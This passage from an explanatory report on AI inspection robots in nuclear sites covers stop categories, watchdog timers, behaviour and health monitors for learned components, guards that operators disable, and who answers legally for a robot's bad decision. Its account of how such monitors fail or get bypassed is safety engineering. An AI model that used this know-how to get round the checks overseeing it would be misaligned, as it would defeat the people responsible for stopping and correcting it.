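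Adelard therefore treats suspecting an error as a separate step from finding it. A supervisor may feel that something is wrong long before they can say what it is, and the system should let them act on that feeling. It should keep searchable records and let them correct its settings or restore an earlier state they trust. In the waste store, the supervisor might notice that three rusty drums look equally hot, suspect the camera and ask for a picture from another angle.

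ONR suggests showing users how uncertain the AI is, so that they trust it to the right degree. But Adelard warns that a learned component's confidence score is at best an approximation and should not be read as a probability, so displaying "94% sure" could make over-trust worse. It may be safer to show the supervisor the raw picture and point out which readings conflict.

### Keeping people able to step in

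A supervisor who no longer knows how to do the job will get little use from a good explanation. ONR expects safety cases to consider how reliance on AI could affect staff's skills, their awareness of what is happening and the site's safety culture, both soon after the AI is introduced and over the long term. It is most concerned about situations where people remain responsible for the final decision or must step in if the AI stops working, and a remote supervisor can easily have both responsibilities.

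The loss of hands-on skill may not show for years. In 1983, Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills by running the plants manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience. A site that introduces robots today has supervisors who have swabbed floors and sorted waste by hand, so its early results may be a poor guide to how well their successors will cope. Adelard says that operators need to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools.

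*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar problem among programmers who supervise AI systems that write software. They become distant from the code they review, which makes even simple faults harder to find and fix. This happens even though they have the finished code in front of them and usually face no safety deadline.

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators take manual control for a short time on each shift. On a schedule like JET's, with about 60 rounds a month, six supervisors could each drive one round a month by hand, or 10% of the rounds. If they matched the robot's speed of about 14 minutes a round, the six rounds would take less than an hour and a half in total. The photographs from those rounds would be less consistent, so the site should choose rounds where a slightly different camera angle doesn't matter.

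Simulators can provide more practice, including for accidents nobody would stage in a real store, but they can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for these, such as how to work out what is wrong from what is already known. She also points out that it is contradictory to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation.

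Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. A manager who justified the robot by cutting the training budget may need to increase that budget instead.

The people who build the robots also rely on specialists' skills. ONR expects specialists to help define the examples an AI learns from, check its results and override it when necessary. If waste sorting became fully automatic and the experienced sorters retired, a site that later received an unfamiliar kind of waste might have nobody who could label the new examples correctly.

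## Can the robot be stopped safely?

A supervisor who suspects a mistake but can't yet explain it can stop the robot and investigate afterwards, but only if the robot is safe where it stops. The supervisor also needs a working link to the robot. There is no link at point 31, so equipment on the robot must trigger any stop there.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. *Stop Categories*, a page by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, summarises them. The right-hand column below applies them to the waste store.

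| Category | Power to the motors | The waste-store robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Loses drive at once and relies on its brakes |
| 1 | Stays on while the machine slows down under control, then goes off | Brakes smoothly, then switches off its motors |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | Stands still, ready to move again |

A category 0 stop depends least on the control system, but it makes the robot's last movements less predictable. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint of an arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path. Inside a glovebox, it might swing a sharp tool into a glove. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but only if the control system still works. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of its controls develops a fault.

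ISO's international standard *Safety of machinery* (2015) sets extra requirements for the emergency stop, usually a red button. A single human action must be enough to trigger it, whatever the machine is doing. It must override every other command and stay in force until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Designers choose between category 0 and category 1 after a risk assessment, and both end with the motors without power.

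ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. That is hard to achieve for a mobile robot, because its designers can't know where it will be when someone presses the button. They have to make stopping acceptable everywhere the robot might go, or keep it out of places where stopping would be dangerous. The standard exempts machines if an emergency stop would not reduce their risk, and the European Union (2026) makes a similar exception in its machinery regulation. Both treat the emergency stop as a backup to other protection, not a replacement for it.

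### When cutting the power makes things worse

Suppose the robot's arm is holding a 200-kilogram drum a metre above the floor when someone cuts the power. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, the drum falls and hits the floor with nearly 2,000 joules of energy, more than 500 times that of the pond robot's collision. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns that a hydraulic arm could also drop on a worker if it loses pressure.

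The European Union's regulation requires designers to prevent loads from falling unexpectedly or creeping dangerously, even if the power fails completely. Designers can use a spring-closed gripper and brakes that clamp the joints when the power goes off. ISO notes that some equipment, such as a magnetic chuck, may have to keep running during an emergency stop. With the right equipment, the arm can hold a drum for hours, but someone still has to work out how to lower it.

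A robot that stops in the only doorway of a room could trap people during a fire. They might push a light robot aside, but probably not a heavy one with locked wheels. A site can reduce this risk by programming the robot not to enter a doorway until there is room to leave on the other side, as drivers do at busy junctions. The robot needs no judgement to follow this rule, as long as somebody has marked the doorways correctly on its map.

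A drone that cuts its power in the air will fall, and in a gassy mine the crash could cause an explosion. It has to land under control and then switch off its motors, much like a category 1 stop. Hovering is closer to category 2, but it drains the battery. Landing requires a suitable place, and the drone may need its camera and an image classifier to find one.

### How many stranded robots are too many?

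A ground robot carrying nothing in an empty aisle can usually lose power without hurting anyone. Someone may have to fetch it, though, and that person's radiation dose counts against the dose the robot has saved.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site carries out 1,000 inspections a year and a worker receives 0.1 mSv on each. The workers' combined dose is 100 person-mSv. If robots do the inspections and get stranded on 1% of runs, people have to go in ten times a year to recover them. If each recovery adds 2 person-mSv, the total is 20 person-mSv, a fifth of the original dose. If robots got stranded on 5% of runs, the 50 recoveries would bring the total back to 100 person-mSv.

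This break-even rate is the dose from one manual inspection divided by the dose from one recovery. If robots tended to get stuck in the most radioactive places, and each recovery involved a dose of 10 mSv, the break-even rate would fall to 1% and the robots in the example would save no dose. The site might then do better to abandon a stranded robot, if it could accept the cost and the extra waste.

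The calculation leaves out who receives the dose. Fifty workers might share the 100 person-mSv from manual inspections and receive 2 mSv each. One specialist who carried out all ten recoveries would receive 20 mSv, the normal UK limit for a radiation worker in a year.

The comparison also leaves out the work people do on robots that don't get stuck. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) reports from workshops with ONR that introducing a robot could mean having to consider its transport, cleaning and maintenance as well as its work in the building. If cleaning gave someone 0.01 mSv after each run, the robots' total would rise from 20 to 30 person-mSv. A full comparison would also include injuries, unfinished inspections and the value of what each method finds.

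A site can measure how often a robot gets stranded much faster than it can measure the robot's judgement, because people easily agree on whether a robot is stuck. After 59 runs without a stranding, the site could be 95% confident that the robot would get stranded on fewer than 5% of runs. On JET's schedule of two rounds a day, 59 runs would take about a month. A robot that had always kept to its route would need more tests before the site let it take detours.

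The benefit of a detour must also outweigh its risk. Investigating the heat saves 0.1 mSv if it spares a worker one inspection. On dose alone, the detour is worthwhile only if the robot's chance of getting stranded on it is below 5%.

### After the link drops

A site can have the robot stop, hold its position, retreat or continue when it loses contact.

| Response | What the robot does | What it has to work out for itself | Main risk |
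|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brakes and switches off its motors | Nothing, once a timer has detected the lost link | It blocks an exit or needs someone to fetch it |
| Hold | Waits with its motors on | How long its battery will last and whether its position is still safe | The battery runs down or the danger grows |
| Retreat | Goes back along its route | Whether the route is still clear, and a way round if it isn't | The route has changed |
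| Continue | Carries on with its work | Any choice its instructions leave open | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Holding position works for short interruptions. The waste-store robot has 25% of its battery left and needs 15% to return. If it uses 1% every six minutes while it waits, it can wait for up to an hour, although a careful designer would program it to return sooner in case the battery estimate is wrong.

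A short retreat may avoid the dilemma at point 31. If the robot last had a signal at point 29, it could go back there, report the heat and let a person choose what to do next. This wouldn't help if the router had failed, because there would be no signal at point 29 either. Retreating could also spread contamination if the robot had driven through a leak on the way in.

A robot needs no judgement to continue if its orders are to finish the survey whatever happens, but it needs a great deal if it may decide whether to stop because of the heat.

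A site can combine these responses in a fixed sequence, for example:

1. Wait two minutes for the link to return.
2. Go back to the last place with a signal and wait there for five minutes.
3. Return to the entrance.
4. If the way is blocked, stop clear of doorways and drums.

Steps 1 to 3 need only automation, except for steering round small obstacles. Step 4 may need more, because the robot has to recognise a place where it won't be in the way.

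The European Union's regulation requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically and immediately if they receive no validation signal within a set time. It also requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

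The regulation is unclear about what a robot may do once it has lost its link. It describes the supervision as "non permanent", so a manufacturer might argue that the supervisory function stays active through a gap in radio contact. A stricter reading would rule out continuing and perhaps even retreating, so somebody would have to fetch the robot from the aisle. The regulation doesn't apply in Great Britain, but companies that also sell to EU customers will probably design for it.

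### Watchdog timers

A robot needs some way to detect that its computer or its link has failed. Engineers often use a watchdog timer, which stops the robot unless it keeps receiving a signal. On the waste-store robot, it could work like this:

1. The timer counts down from half a second.
2. The main computer sends it a signal every tenth of a second, and each signal restarts the countdown.
3. If the computer crashes, the signals cease and the countdown reaches zero.
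4. The timer opens a relay, which cuts power to the wheels and lets spring-loaded brakes close.

At half a metre per second, the robot travels up to 25 centimetres before the timer acts, and then travels further while braking. Another timer can check for signals from the control room and, if they stop, start the lost-link sequence instead of cutting the power.

A watchdog detects only missing signals. Software may steer the robot into a drum while still sending every signal on time, so something must also check what the robot is doing.

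### Adelard's monitors

Adelard describes three kinds of automatic monitor for systems that contain AI:

- An environment monitor checks that conditions are suitable for the AI. In the waste store, it might measure the light level, because the drum classifier learned from well-lit pictures.
- A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the AI, such as an unstable output.
- A behaviour monitor checks the AI's output against fixed limits, such as a top speed or a boundary on the map.

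Checking whether a drum resembles those in the training pictures is much harder than measuring light. Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A site could instead limit the robot to conditions it can measure, or add lamps so that the light is always good enough. Health monitors are usually part of the AI or depend on its outputs, so they are about as hard to trust as the AI itself.

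Behaviour monitors are easier to build from simple parts, but their limits have to allow for the robot's stopping distance.

Adelard sets the limits by defining a safe region, where the system stays safe, and an effective region, where its supplier has shown that it works. The conditions expected at the site in normal use should lie inside both.

Suppose the robot is safe below a certain speed, but its classifier works only in good light. If a lamp fails, the robot leaves the effective region but is still safe, so a monitor could let it drive slowly back to a lit aisle. If the robot goes too fast beside a drum in good light, it leaves the safe region even though the classifier is working, and the monitor should stop it at once. A minor problem that leaves the robot inside both regions may need no intervention.

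Every monitor also needs a recovery strategy, which usually means reaching a safe state, handing over to another system, or both. Adelard expects most handovers to go to a person, because conventional equipment is unlikely to be able to do the AI's work. At point 31 nobody can take over, so the monitor is useful only if the robot can reach a safe state on its own.

### A program that can only stop the robot

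Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a behaviour monitor for a four-wheeled inspection robot. The robot ran on ROS, a widely used set of software for connecting a robot's parts. Many of the available ROS packages have no formal proof that they work correctly. The team left ordinary ROS software in charge of navigation and added a separate safety program:

1. A laser scanner measures the distance to nearby objects.
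2. If the nearest is less than 5 centimetres away, the safety program records that the robot is too close.
3. The program's only rule responds by sending a stop signal.
4. A small program between the navigation software and the wheels replaces every driving command with a speed of zero.
5. When the stop signals cease, driving commands pass through again.

This is not an emergency stop in ISO's sense, because step 5 lets the robot move again without a human reset. But if the obstacle is a drum, it won't move away, so the robot would presumably stay where it was until somebody helped.

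Benjumea and colleagues used model checking to prove that whenever the safety program registers that the robot is too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. Using a simplified model of the small program in step 4, they also proved that this program sends a speed of zero whenever it has received a stop request.

The proof shows only that the robot will stop eventually, because the model checker couldn't handle deadlines. This is a serious limitation. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a late stop could be useless. The proof also doesn't cover errors in the laser readings, delayed messages or wheels that fail to respond.

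The researchers then tested the robot in a simulated nuclear store, where it had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety program stopped it so often that they adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe routes, but the program still stopped it several more times. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, they moved some obstacles from their mapped positions and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the limit. The researchers don't report how many trials they ran, so the tests show that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

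The safety program shared a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software, although Benjumea and colleagues intend to give a finished version separate equipment. They accept that a hardware cut-off could do the job of their current rule, much as the pond robot's whiskers do. They think a safety program would be more useful for responses that a switch can't provide, such as following stored waypoints back to a door, but they have not built this yet.

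### Stops that nobody needed

The frequent stops in the simulation illustrate a problem with any guard. If a real danger arises on 1 round in 500 and the guard stops the robot needlessly on 1 round in 20, operators will deal with about 25 needless stops for every useful one.

Needless stops can cause harm too. At that rate, there would be about 50 in 1,000 rounds. If people had to recover the robot after one in ten of them, at a dose of 2 mSv per recovery, the guard would add 10 person-mSv a year to the 20 in the earlier example.

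A small change in how many missed signals trigger a stop can greatly change how often a remotely controlled robot stops. Suppose a robot is sent ten radio signals a second and loses one in ten at random. If it stops after three missed signals in a row, it will stop about every two minutes. If it waits for five, it will stop about once every three hours. At half a metre per second, the longer wait lets it travel only 10 centimetres further. Real interference tends to come in bursts, so a site would have to measure its own radio link to choose the setting.

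Operators may switch off a guard that stops the robot needlessly, as with the pond robot's whiskers. The German accident insurance body DGUV treats this as foreseeable misuse in its guidance on industrial robots, so designers should expect it. OSHA tells its inspectors to check that nobody has disabled or removed a robot's safeguards.

| Guard | Dangerous approaches it misses while switched on | Rounds with the guard off | Total missed |
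|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | About 10% |
| Relaxed | 1 in 100 | None | 1% |

In this invented example, the strict guard misses about ten times as many dangerous approaches as the relaxed one, because operators turn it off on a tenth of the rounds. Locking the guard on would prevent this, but managers might then give up on the robot and send workers in again. Removing the cause of the stops is usually better, as the Safe-ROS team tried to do by changing the robot's routes. A site could also make the robot slow down half a metre from an obstacle and stop only if it keeps getting closer.

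### Keeping the stop separate

If the same software chooses the route and decides when to stop, one error can make both decisions wrong. A robot that misidentifies a grey drum as clear floor will drive towards it without braking.

Suppose the robot's software makes a dangerous move once in 1,000 rounds, and a separate guard fails to stop 1 in 100 of them. If their failures are independent, there will be one accident in 100,000 rounds. But if both rely on the same laser scanner, and a scanner fault causes a collision once in 10,000 rounds, there will be about 11 accidents in 100,000 rounds. Scanner faults cause ten of these, so making the guard's software ten times better would prevent fewer than one of the 11.

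Taylor and Benjumea's *Nuclear Inspection Case Study* cites ONR's principles in support of safety systems that are physically separate and independent. The European Union's regulation requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. It also forbids changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes as it learns. A separate guard also simplifies the safety case, since engineers can retrain the drum classifier without proving again that the guard will cut the power.

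This separation works well when the safe state is simple, such as standing still. A drone over a flooded tunnel has no equally simple safe state, and its image classifier may be the only component that can find dry ground. A ground robot beside an overheating drum may have to leave by a route it hasn't used before. A guard that only cuts the power would make both situations worse.

Finding a safe place and checking it can be separate jobs. Adelard suggests that for some uses, AI could propose a solution and conventional equipment could check it before anything acted on it. The drone's classifier could propose a landing place, and a laser could check that it was large and flat enough. The check would need another sensor to rule out still water, which is also flat. If the check rejected every proposal, the drone would still have to come down before its battery ran out.

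Site staff can make this less likely by choosing landing places in advance and keeping the drone within reach of one, or by storing a ground robot's escape routes in its safety system. They can't do either in a mine that nobody has mapped since a collapse. If they send a robot in anyway, they are relying on its decision-making software for safety, and the safety case has to justify that reliance.

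## Who answers for a bad decision?

When a site relies on a robot's decision-making software for safety, somebody has to answer for the software's bad choices. Suppose the waste-store robot passes a damp patch under a pipe on its evening round. A learned component classifies the patch as condensation, and the robot follows its rules and postpones a closer inspection until morning. But the pipe is leaking contaminated water. By morning the water has spread across a walkway, and a contractor who walks through it receives a dose of 3 mSv that an evening inspection would have prevented.

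Several people contributed to this. A supplier trained the classifier and updated it six weeks earlier. A manager at the site decided that the robot should finish its survey before investigating minor findings. A remote supervisor had a list of 60 findings on the screen that evening, with "moisture, low priority" about halfway down.

Asking who is responsible could mean any of four things.

| Question | Usual answer at a UK nuclear site | What it turns on |
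|---|---|---|
| Who had to prevent the harm? | The dutyholder, with narrower duties on suppliers and staff | Whether they did everything reasonably practicable |
| Who pays compensation? | The dutyholder, for injuries caused by radiation | Whether the radiation caused the injury |
| Whom may a court punish? | Usually the company, sometimes an individual | Proof of an offence |
| Who owes an explanation? | The dutyholder, often with the supplier's help | What the site and the robot recorded |

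### Why the dutyholder stays accountable

A site can pay another company to build the robot and train its software, and can hand over some of the governance work, but ONR states in its 2026 sandbox report that legal accountability remains with the dutyholder. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff and anyone else their work affects, so far as is reasonably practicable. An employer facing prosecution has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

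British courts can already hold a company responsible for work it gives to a contractor. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), a chemical company argued that it was not responsible for a flash fire that burned a contractor's employee during repairs to a tank. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction because the repairs were part of its own business. A company that blamed its robot would probably have an even weaker defence, because a robot, unlike a contractor, has no legal duties.

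The 1974 Act also places duties on suppliers, who must make equipment for use at work as safe as is reasonably practicable, and on employees, who must take reasonable care. Prosecutors can charge a director whose neglect led to the company's offence, but the defendant is usually the company. In 2019, for example, a court fined Sellafield Ltd £380,000 after a puncture wound left plutonium in a glovebox worker's body.

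After the leak, a prosecutor would examine how the site had planned the work. They would ask whether anyone had measured how often the classifier missed leaks, and whether the site could have put a cheap moisture sensor under the pipe. A site with good answers might have committed no offence, even though its robot made the wrong choice.

Supporters of human control say that keeping a person in charge makes it easier to establish who is responsible. This makes little difference to the company, which is accountable whether a person or a robot puts off the inspection. The responsibility of individual staff is less clear. The three nuclear regulators accept that once a machine makes decisions, a human "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour, and they expect this to affect matters such as the licensing of reactor operators.

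### Who pays after a radiation accident

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear installation liable for nuclear damage. The injured person does not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and cannot claim from the supplier. Governments chose this arrangement partly so that victims would not have to work out which of many companies had made the mistake. It also meant that suppliers did not each have to insure against a nuclear disaster.

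The UK applies the Paris Convention through the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Since January 2022, an operator's maximum liability for a major site has been rising in yearly steps from €700 million to €1.2 billion. People can claim for personal injury up to 30 years after an incident.

If the contractor became ill, the claim would therefore go to the site's operator, regardless of who trained the classifier. The operator could recover the money only from the supplier, if their contract allowed it, or from an individual who had deliberately caused the damage. This is convenient for the contractor but gives the supplier little financial reason to improve the classifier unless the operator writes one into the contract.

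The contractor would still have to show that radiation caused the illness. A dose of 3 mSv adds about 1 in 7,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer, on the usual estimate of about 5% per 1,000 mSv, so the claim would probably fail. Some UK nuclear employers and unions run a scheme that makes partial payments for radiation-linked diseases once the estimated chance that radiation caused the illness reaches 20%, but the chance from this dose would be far lower. The site could still face prosecution for exposing the contractor to a risk.

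Channelling covers only nuclear damage. If the robot's arm crushed the contractor's foot, ordinary injury law would apply, as it would in a mine or on an offshore platform. Offshore companies often agree by contract that each will pay for injuries to its own staff, regardless of fault, so a payment, as under channelling, doesn't establish who was to blame.

### Three EU laws with different start dates

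Companies that sell robots in the European Union are preparing for three changes in the law. None had taken effect for new robots by early October 2026, and none applies directly to a site in Great Britain.

| Law | Start date | Does it cover the leak robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Usually, with an exception for some nuclear equipment |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Yes for ordinary injuries, but no for nuclear damage that the conventions cover |
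| AI Act's high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only if its AI falls into a high-risk category |

The Machinery Regulation, which contains the stopping rules already described, sets safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine. It excludes machinery for nuclear installations if meeting those requirements could undermine nuclear safety. Using an ordinary inspection robot in a nuclear building does not by itself exempt it.

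The Product Liability Directive sets out who pays when a defective product injures someone, and the revised version expressly includes software. A technician injured by the robot's arm could claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but a technician with a radiation injury would normally have to claim from the nuclear operator. Companies can't use the directive to recover their own losses.

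The AI Act adds duties such as record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. An amending law postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They apply first to uses that the Act itself lists, including some safety systems in electricity supply, and later to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

For regulated products, whether a robot counts as high-risk under the AI Act depends on whether its AI serves as a safety component and whether the product needs an independent check before sale. Containing AI isn't enough by itself. A leak classifier that protects people might qualify, but one that only sorts photographs for a monthly report probably wouldn't. The Act overlaps with the machinery rules, and lawmakers have tried to avoid duplicate checks, so a manufacturer has to establish which law sets each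 requirement.

### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

The law can make a company pay or face prosecution, but people may still want to know whether anyone deserves blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody does for the actions of some machines. His premise is that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

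The operating manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes, because nobody using a candle properly expects it to explode.

A machine that keeps learning while in use may do things that nobody could have predicted when writing its manual. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films each stretch of ground, records how easily it crossed, and uses this information to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was suitable, and that the rover acted on information it had gathered after landing.

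He thinks programmers gradually lose control as they move from readable rules to neural networks. If a system keeps learning by trial and error while it works, tests of what it has learned go out of date, and mistakes become a normal part of how it improves.

Suppose that on 200 earlier rounds, every damp patch near that pipe turned out to be condensation, so the leak robot gradually learned to stop treating them as urgent. The supplier never saw those rounds, the manager didn't choose what the robot learned, and the supervisor didn't know its behaviour had changed. Matthias would say that nobody had enough control to deserve blame for the missed leak.

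His argument is weaker for the systems that UK regulators have examined most closely, because the classifiers in those systems stop learning before they enter service. The supplier and the site can test the exact version the robot will use. They can't predict that it will misread this patch, but they might find that it misreads 1 leak in 20.

Matthias doesn't think such figures settle the matter, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't rule out a particular error. But people often deserve blame for taking a known risk, even if they couldn't have predicted when it would cause harm. A manager who knew the 1-in-20 figure, let the robot postpone leak inspections and provided no other way to detect a leak made a choice entirely under human control. Matthias comes close to accepting this when he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning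 elevators without properly advertising their dangers.

Sven Nyholm gives a different reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He accepts that a machine can act in a limited sense, but describes it as a subordinate in a partnership that people lead. To identify who is responsible, he would ask whose goals the machine is pursuing, who supervises it, and who can stop or update it. For the leak robot, the answers would be the site, which assigned the survey and could have withdrawn the robot, and the supplier, which could change its software.

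This is a good way to decide who should prevent the next missed leak, but it is less convincing as proof that a particular person deserves blame for this one. The supplier's engineer may have assumed that the site had moisture sensors, and the manager may have assumed that the classifier rarely missed anything. Each assumption might have been reasonable given what the other company had said.

Some accidents will therefore have no culprit, as some did before robots could learn. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, when each radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody would blame the technician, and society shares such losses through taxes and insurance. Under the nuclear conventions, victims similarly receive compensation without proof that anyone was at fault, so the gap Matthias describes is a bigger problem for punishment than for compensation.

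### Blame for the nearest operator

People may blame someone for a bad decision even when nobody had much control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and a relief valve then stuck open. Operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off the emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. More than a third of the core melted.

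Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper headline blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had left out information the operators needed, and managers had known for weeks about problems with the blocked pipe. Elish objects to treating the last people to touch the controls as the whole cause.

Safety rules can encourage the same mistake. According to Elish, an aircraft autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots failed to recover from a stall, and the aircraft hit the sea about four minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had behaved as certified, so under that rule only the pilots could have failed.

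A waste store could make its supervisor answerable for an impossible job with one sentence in a procedure, such as "the supervisor is responsible for reviewing all findings". If there were 60 findings and each took two minutes to review, the supervisor would need two hours, but the site might allow only half an hour. Blaming the supervisor would be much fairer if there had been only six findings and the supervisor had spent the evening watching a film.

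The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and press coverage and lawsuits focused on the software and its manufacturer. The technicians could not tell from the machine that anything was wrong. Investigators had also already looked into the causes by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Elish writes about public opinion on blame rather than legal liability, but she warns that early press coverage can influence official inquiries too.

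### A conviction after the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elish discusses the crash but wrote before the courts had dealt with it.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also arranged for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving.

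The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, the vehicle's operator, was the only person a court punished. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

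The criminal case rested largely on evidence that Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone when she should have been watching the road. This makes her an awkward example of Elish's argument, since she had neglected the one task she was there to do. But the case ended in a plea, so no jury compared her conduct with Uber's decisions to disable the braking and rely on a single driver. The investigators spread responsibility more widely than the prosecutors did, probably because they were trying to prevent future crashes.

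### Control without a hand on the controls

If accountability required a person to control every movement, the site could never let the robot work out of radio contact. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) offer a less demanding standard. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, but they also apply it to civilian machines such as self-driving cars. They set two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

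The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If people at the waste store want the robot to investigate leaks promptly because leaks can hurt someone, it should investigate when there is a leak and behave differently when there is none.

A classifier can give correct answers for months without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven describe one that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. The leak classifier might have learned to detect shine, because the supplier photographed every leak under a bright lamp. It would then miss a leak in a dark corner, however much people at the site cared about leaks. Engineers could check for this by testing it on photographs of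 the same puddle in different light.

The tracing condition requires that people can trace the system's actions back to at least one human involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and to accept that others may hold them responsible for what it does. Their responsibility can rest on an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

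If the waste-store robot missed the leak because of the lamp, but an engineer had known about the weakness and approved the robot anyway, the robot would fail the tracking condition but pass the tracing condition, because the failure could be traced to that engineer. If nobody at the site or the supplier understood the classifier well enough to foresee the problem, the robot would fail both. The dutyholder would still be legally accountable, so a site can satisfy the law on this point without having the kind of control the philosophers want.

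Now suppose the classifier recognised the leak, but the manager had ranked finishing the survey first. The robot did what the manager wanted, for the manager's reasons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue a bad goal. The robot's bad decision is then the manager's, and the manager should answer for it.

The two conditions are useful for a site operator to check before sending the robot in. The operator still has to decide how reliably a classifier must respond to real leaks, and whose reasons should prevail if the manager and the cleaning staff disagree.

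### What a decision log should record

The more complex a system is, the harder it is to give the account that people expect when something goes wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash because the car had recorded what its sensors detected and how its software classified it. To explain the missed leak, the site would need a similar log, containing at least:

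- the picture of the damp patch and any other sensor readings
- the classifier's answer and the version of the software that gave it
- the rule that postponed the inspection, and who approved that rule
- what appeared on the supervisor's screen, when it appeared, and whether the supervisor opened it.

Storing the log is cheap enough. A round with 60 findings of 5 megabytes each would produce 300 megabytes, so two rounds a day would produce about 220 gigabytes a year. The robot should copy the log to the site whenever it has a connection, in case the robot is lost or too contaminated to bring back.

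The EU's machinery rules require manufacturers of some self-learning machines to make it possible to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems. Both periods are much shorter than the 30 years in which someone can bring a claim for a radiation injury in the UK. The standard conditions of a UK nuclear site licence already require operators to keep many safety records for 30 years, and keeping records of robot decisions for as long would take under 7 terabytes of storage.

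Logs can also lead an inquiry to blame the wrong person. If the system recorded every click the supervisor made but not why the software marked the leak as low priority, the inquiry would find it easiest to criticise the supervisor. The system should log the software's decisions, and the reasons for them, in at least as much detail as the supervisor's actions.

Even a complete log won't show why a neural network mistook a leak for condensation, but engineers can look for the cause in other ways. The three nuclear regulators suggest building systems from separate modules so that engineers can trace a fault to a particular module. If the site has kept the software the robot was using at the time, engineers can also test it on altered versions of the image. If the classifier changes its answer to "leak" when they brighten the image, the original was likely too dark. A robot that has kept learning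 since the accident won't give reliable evidence unless someone saved a copy of its software from that day.

### Secrets and updates

Even with the log, the site may be unable to explain the decision because the supplier doesn't want to share some of what it knows. ONR warns of intellectual property disputes when dutyholders ask suppliers for evidence about AI components or the data used to train them. It expects a dutyholder to act as an "intelligent customer" that understands what it is buying, including how the product can fail. ONR adds that the nuclear sector has few people with the skills to do this for AI.

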